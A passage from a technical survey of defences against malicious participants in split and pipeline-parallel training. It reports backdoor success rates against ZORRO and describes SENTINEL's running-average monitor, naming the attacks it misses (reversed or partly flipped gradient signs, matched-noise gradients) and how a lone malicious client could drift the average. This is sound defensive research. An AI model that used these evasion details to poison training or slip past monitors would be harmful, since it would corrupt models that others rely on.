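| Fashion-MNIST | 1.4 | 1.2 | 86.2 | 58.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 55.9 | 100.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of photographs) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 66.9 | 94.1 |
| Forest Cover Type (tabular data) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 95.0 |

The MNIST figure comes from one bad run out of three and contradicts the paper's main claim that success stays below 6 per cent. *ZORRO* attributes it to chance, because clients removed every poisoned checkpoint. In a follow-up test, clean MNIST models also gave a single, arbitrary label to every image with the trigger. If that label happens to be the attacker's target, the backdoor appears to work perfectly.

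The results depend on the settings. With a factor of 0.5 instead of 0.7, the CIFAR-10 backdoor worked 34.9 per cent of the time. With no adjustment, the backdoor never worked, but clients ignored the newest clean checkpoint so often that accuracy fell to 23.6 per cent. Passing on one checkpoint instead of three raised backdoor success to 35.4 per cent. Attackers who knew the defence succeeded between 1.3 and 6.2 per cent of the time.

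Each proof took less than ten seconds for client layers with a million weights. At ten seconds per turn, 50 rounds with ten clients would require about 83 minutes of proofs, and the next client would have to wait for each proof to finish. The ResNet-18 client layers have fewer than 15,000 weights, so their proofs should be much faster. But the timings come from a powerful server, and a phone could take much longer. Communication stayed below 200 megabytes even for ten million weights.

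### Comparing messages with a running average

SENTINEL checks messages during training instead of waiting for a turn to end. Dolatabadi and colleagues designed it for the pipeline-parallel language models described earlier, in which each group of layers has several copies running on different machines. Trusted verifiers between the groups keep a running average m of the activations:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1 × (average of the latest activations from all copies)

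Verifiers keep a similar running average for gradients, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. When a message arrives, the verifier measures its distance from the running average in four ways, including the average size of the difference and the share of entries with the opposite sign. It flags the message if any distance is unusually large compared with those from the last 100 steps. Flagged messages do not change the running average. Five violations normally lead to a ban, though a worker can clear them by behaving well. One extreme violation is enough for a ban.

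The table shows the results for the 0.6-billion-weight model when a quarter of the workers at each stage are malicious. Without an attack, the defended model's final validation loss was 3.819.

| Attack | Malicious workers caught (%) | Final loss with SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|
| False activations, all types tested | 92–100 | 3.809–3.841 |
| Gradients replaced with zeros, ones, random or old values | 100 | 3.816–3.829 |
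| Gradients with added noise | 100 | 3.828 |
| Gradients replaced with noise of matching mean and spread | 75–79 | 3.943–3.968 |
| Gradients with every sign reversed | 0 | 3.893 |
| Gradients with 1, 10 or 30 per cent of signs flipped | 0 | 3.944–3.990 |

The defence probably missed these attacks because gradients change a lot between mini-batches, which keeps their running average close to zero. A gradient g is then almost as far from the average m as its reverse −g is, so a reversed gradient looks as normal as a genuine one. Activations are more consistent, so reversing them changes their distance from the average more.

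Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that undetected attacks do limited harm. They prove that if fewer than half the workers at each stage are malicious and the threshold τ is fixed, training converges to a region around a point where the gradient is zero, and the size of this region is proportional to τ. The proof does not guarantee that the final loss will be close to the loss without an attack. In the experiments, the undetected sign attacks raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.17. That increases perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, by about 8 to 19 per cent.

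A split-learning server could act as the verifier without needing several clients to send messages at once. An experiment by Dolatabadi and colleagues suggests that past messages are a useful reference. When their system compared activations only with the current average across workers, it still caught all the attackers, but most of the workers it flagged were honest and the final loss rose to 6.248. A split-learning server could also skip its update to φ for a suspicious mini-batch, which would prevent some of the damage without a rollback.

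The running average is less reliable when only one client is active. In SENTINEL, it always includes many honest messages, but in a queue the current client supplies every new message, so after 22 accepted steps about 90 per cent of the average comes from that client. A malicious client could then gradually shift the average the server uses to judge it. SENTINEL caught every attacker in a test where the attackers knew the defence, but Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute this to the honest majority, which a queue lacks during a malicious client's turn. If the server instead froze the average before each turn, an honest client with unusual data might look suspicious.

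SENTINEL also requires every worker to be honest for the first 1,000 steps, which is difficult to ensure. In Park and colleagues' MNIST setting, that is slightly more than a full round, so every client would have to behave honestly during its first turn. Detection took about six or seven steps for most false activations, early enough to stop most of a 79-step turn. For matched-noise gradients, it took between 102 and 230 steps on average, longer than the whole turn.

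Some attacks in split learning would never reach the verifier. In ordinary split learning, a malicious client receives a correct cut-layer gradient and alters it on its own device, so the server has no false gradient to inspect. The damage may show later in the client's activations, but with label flipping the activations are genuine from the start. SENTINEL avoids these problems only because honest participants run the first and last layers. Its bound also excludes false weights, so it does not cover the hand-over.

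### Assumptions, coverage and cost

| Defence | Main assumptions | Damage it can detect or avoid | Damage it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon-SL | At most N malicious clients; shared examples that represent the task | Lower accuracy, whether it comes from labels, activations or gradients; substituted weights, if an honest client receives them | Backdoors; attacks during the extra passes of Pigeon-SL+ | Discards N of every N + 1 groups; with N = 3, Pigeon-SL+ processes about twice as many examples as ordinary training |
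| SafeSplit | More than half the clients are honest | Unusual changes to φ, especially from backdoors | False client layers at the hand-over | One stored copy of φ per client; some lost honest turns |
| ZORRO | One clean checkpoint at the start; an attacker that preserves accuracy | Unusually large changes to the client's layers, including crude substitution | Damage to φ that comes with small changes to the client's layers | A proof after every turn, taking under ten seconds for a million client weights on a powerful server |
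| SENTINEL | Trusted verifiers; an honest warm-up; honest first and last layers; an honest majority at each stage | Unusual activations and many kinds of false gradient | Reversed gradients, flipped labels and false weights at the hand-over | A check on every message |
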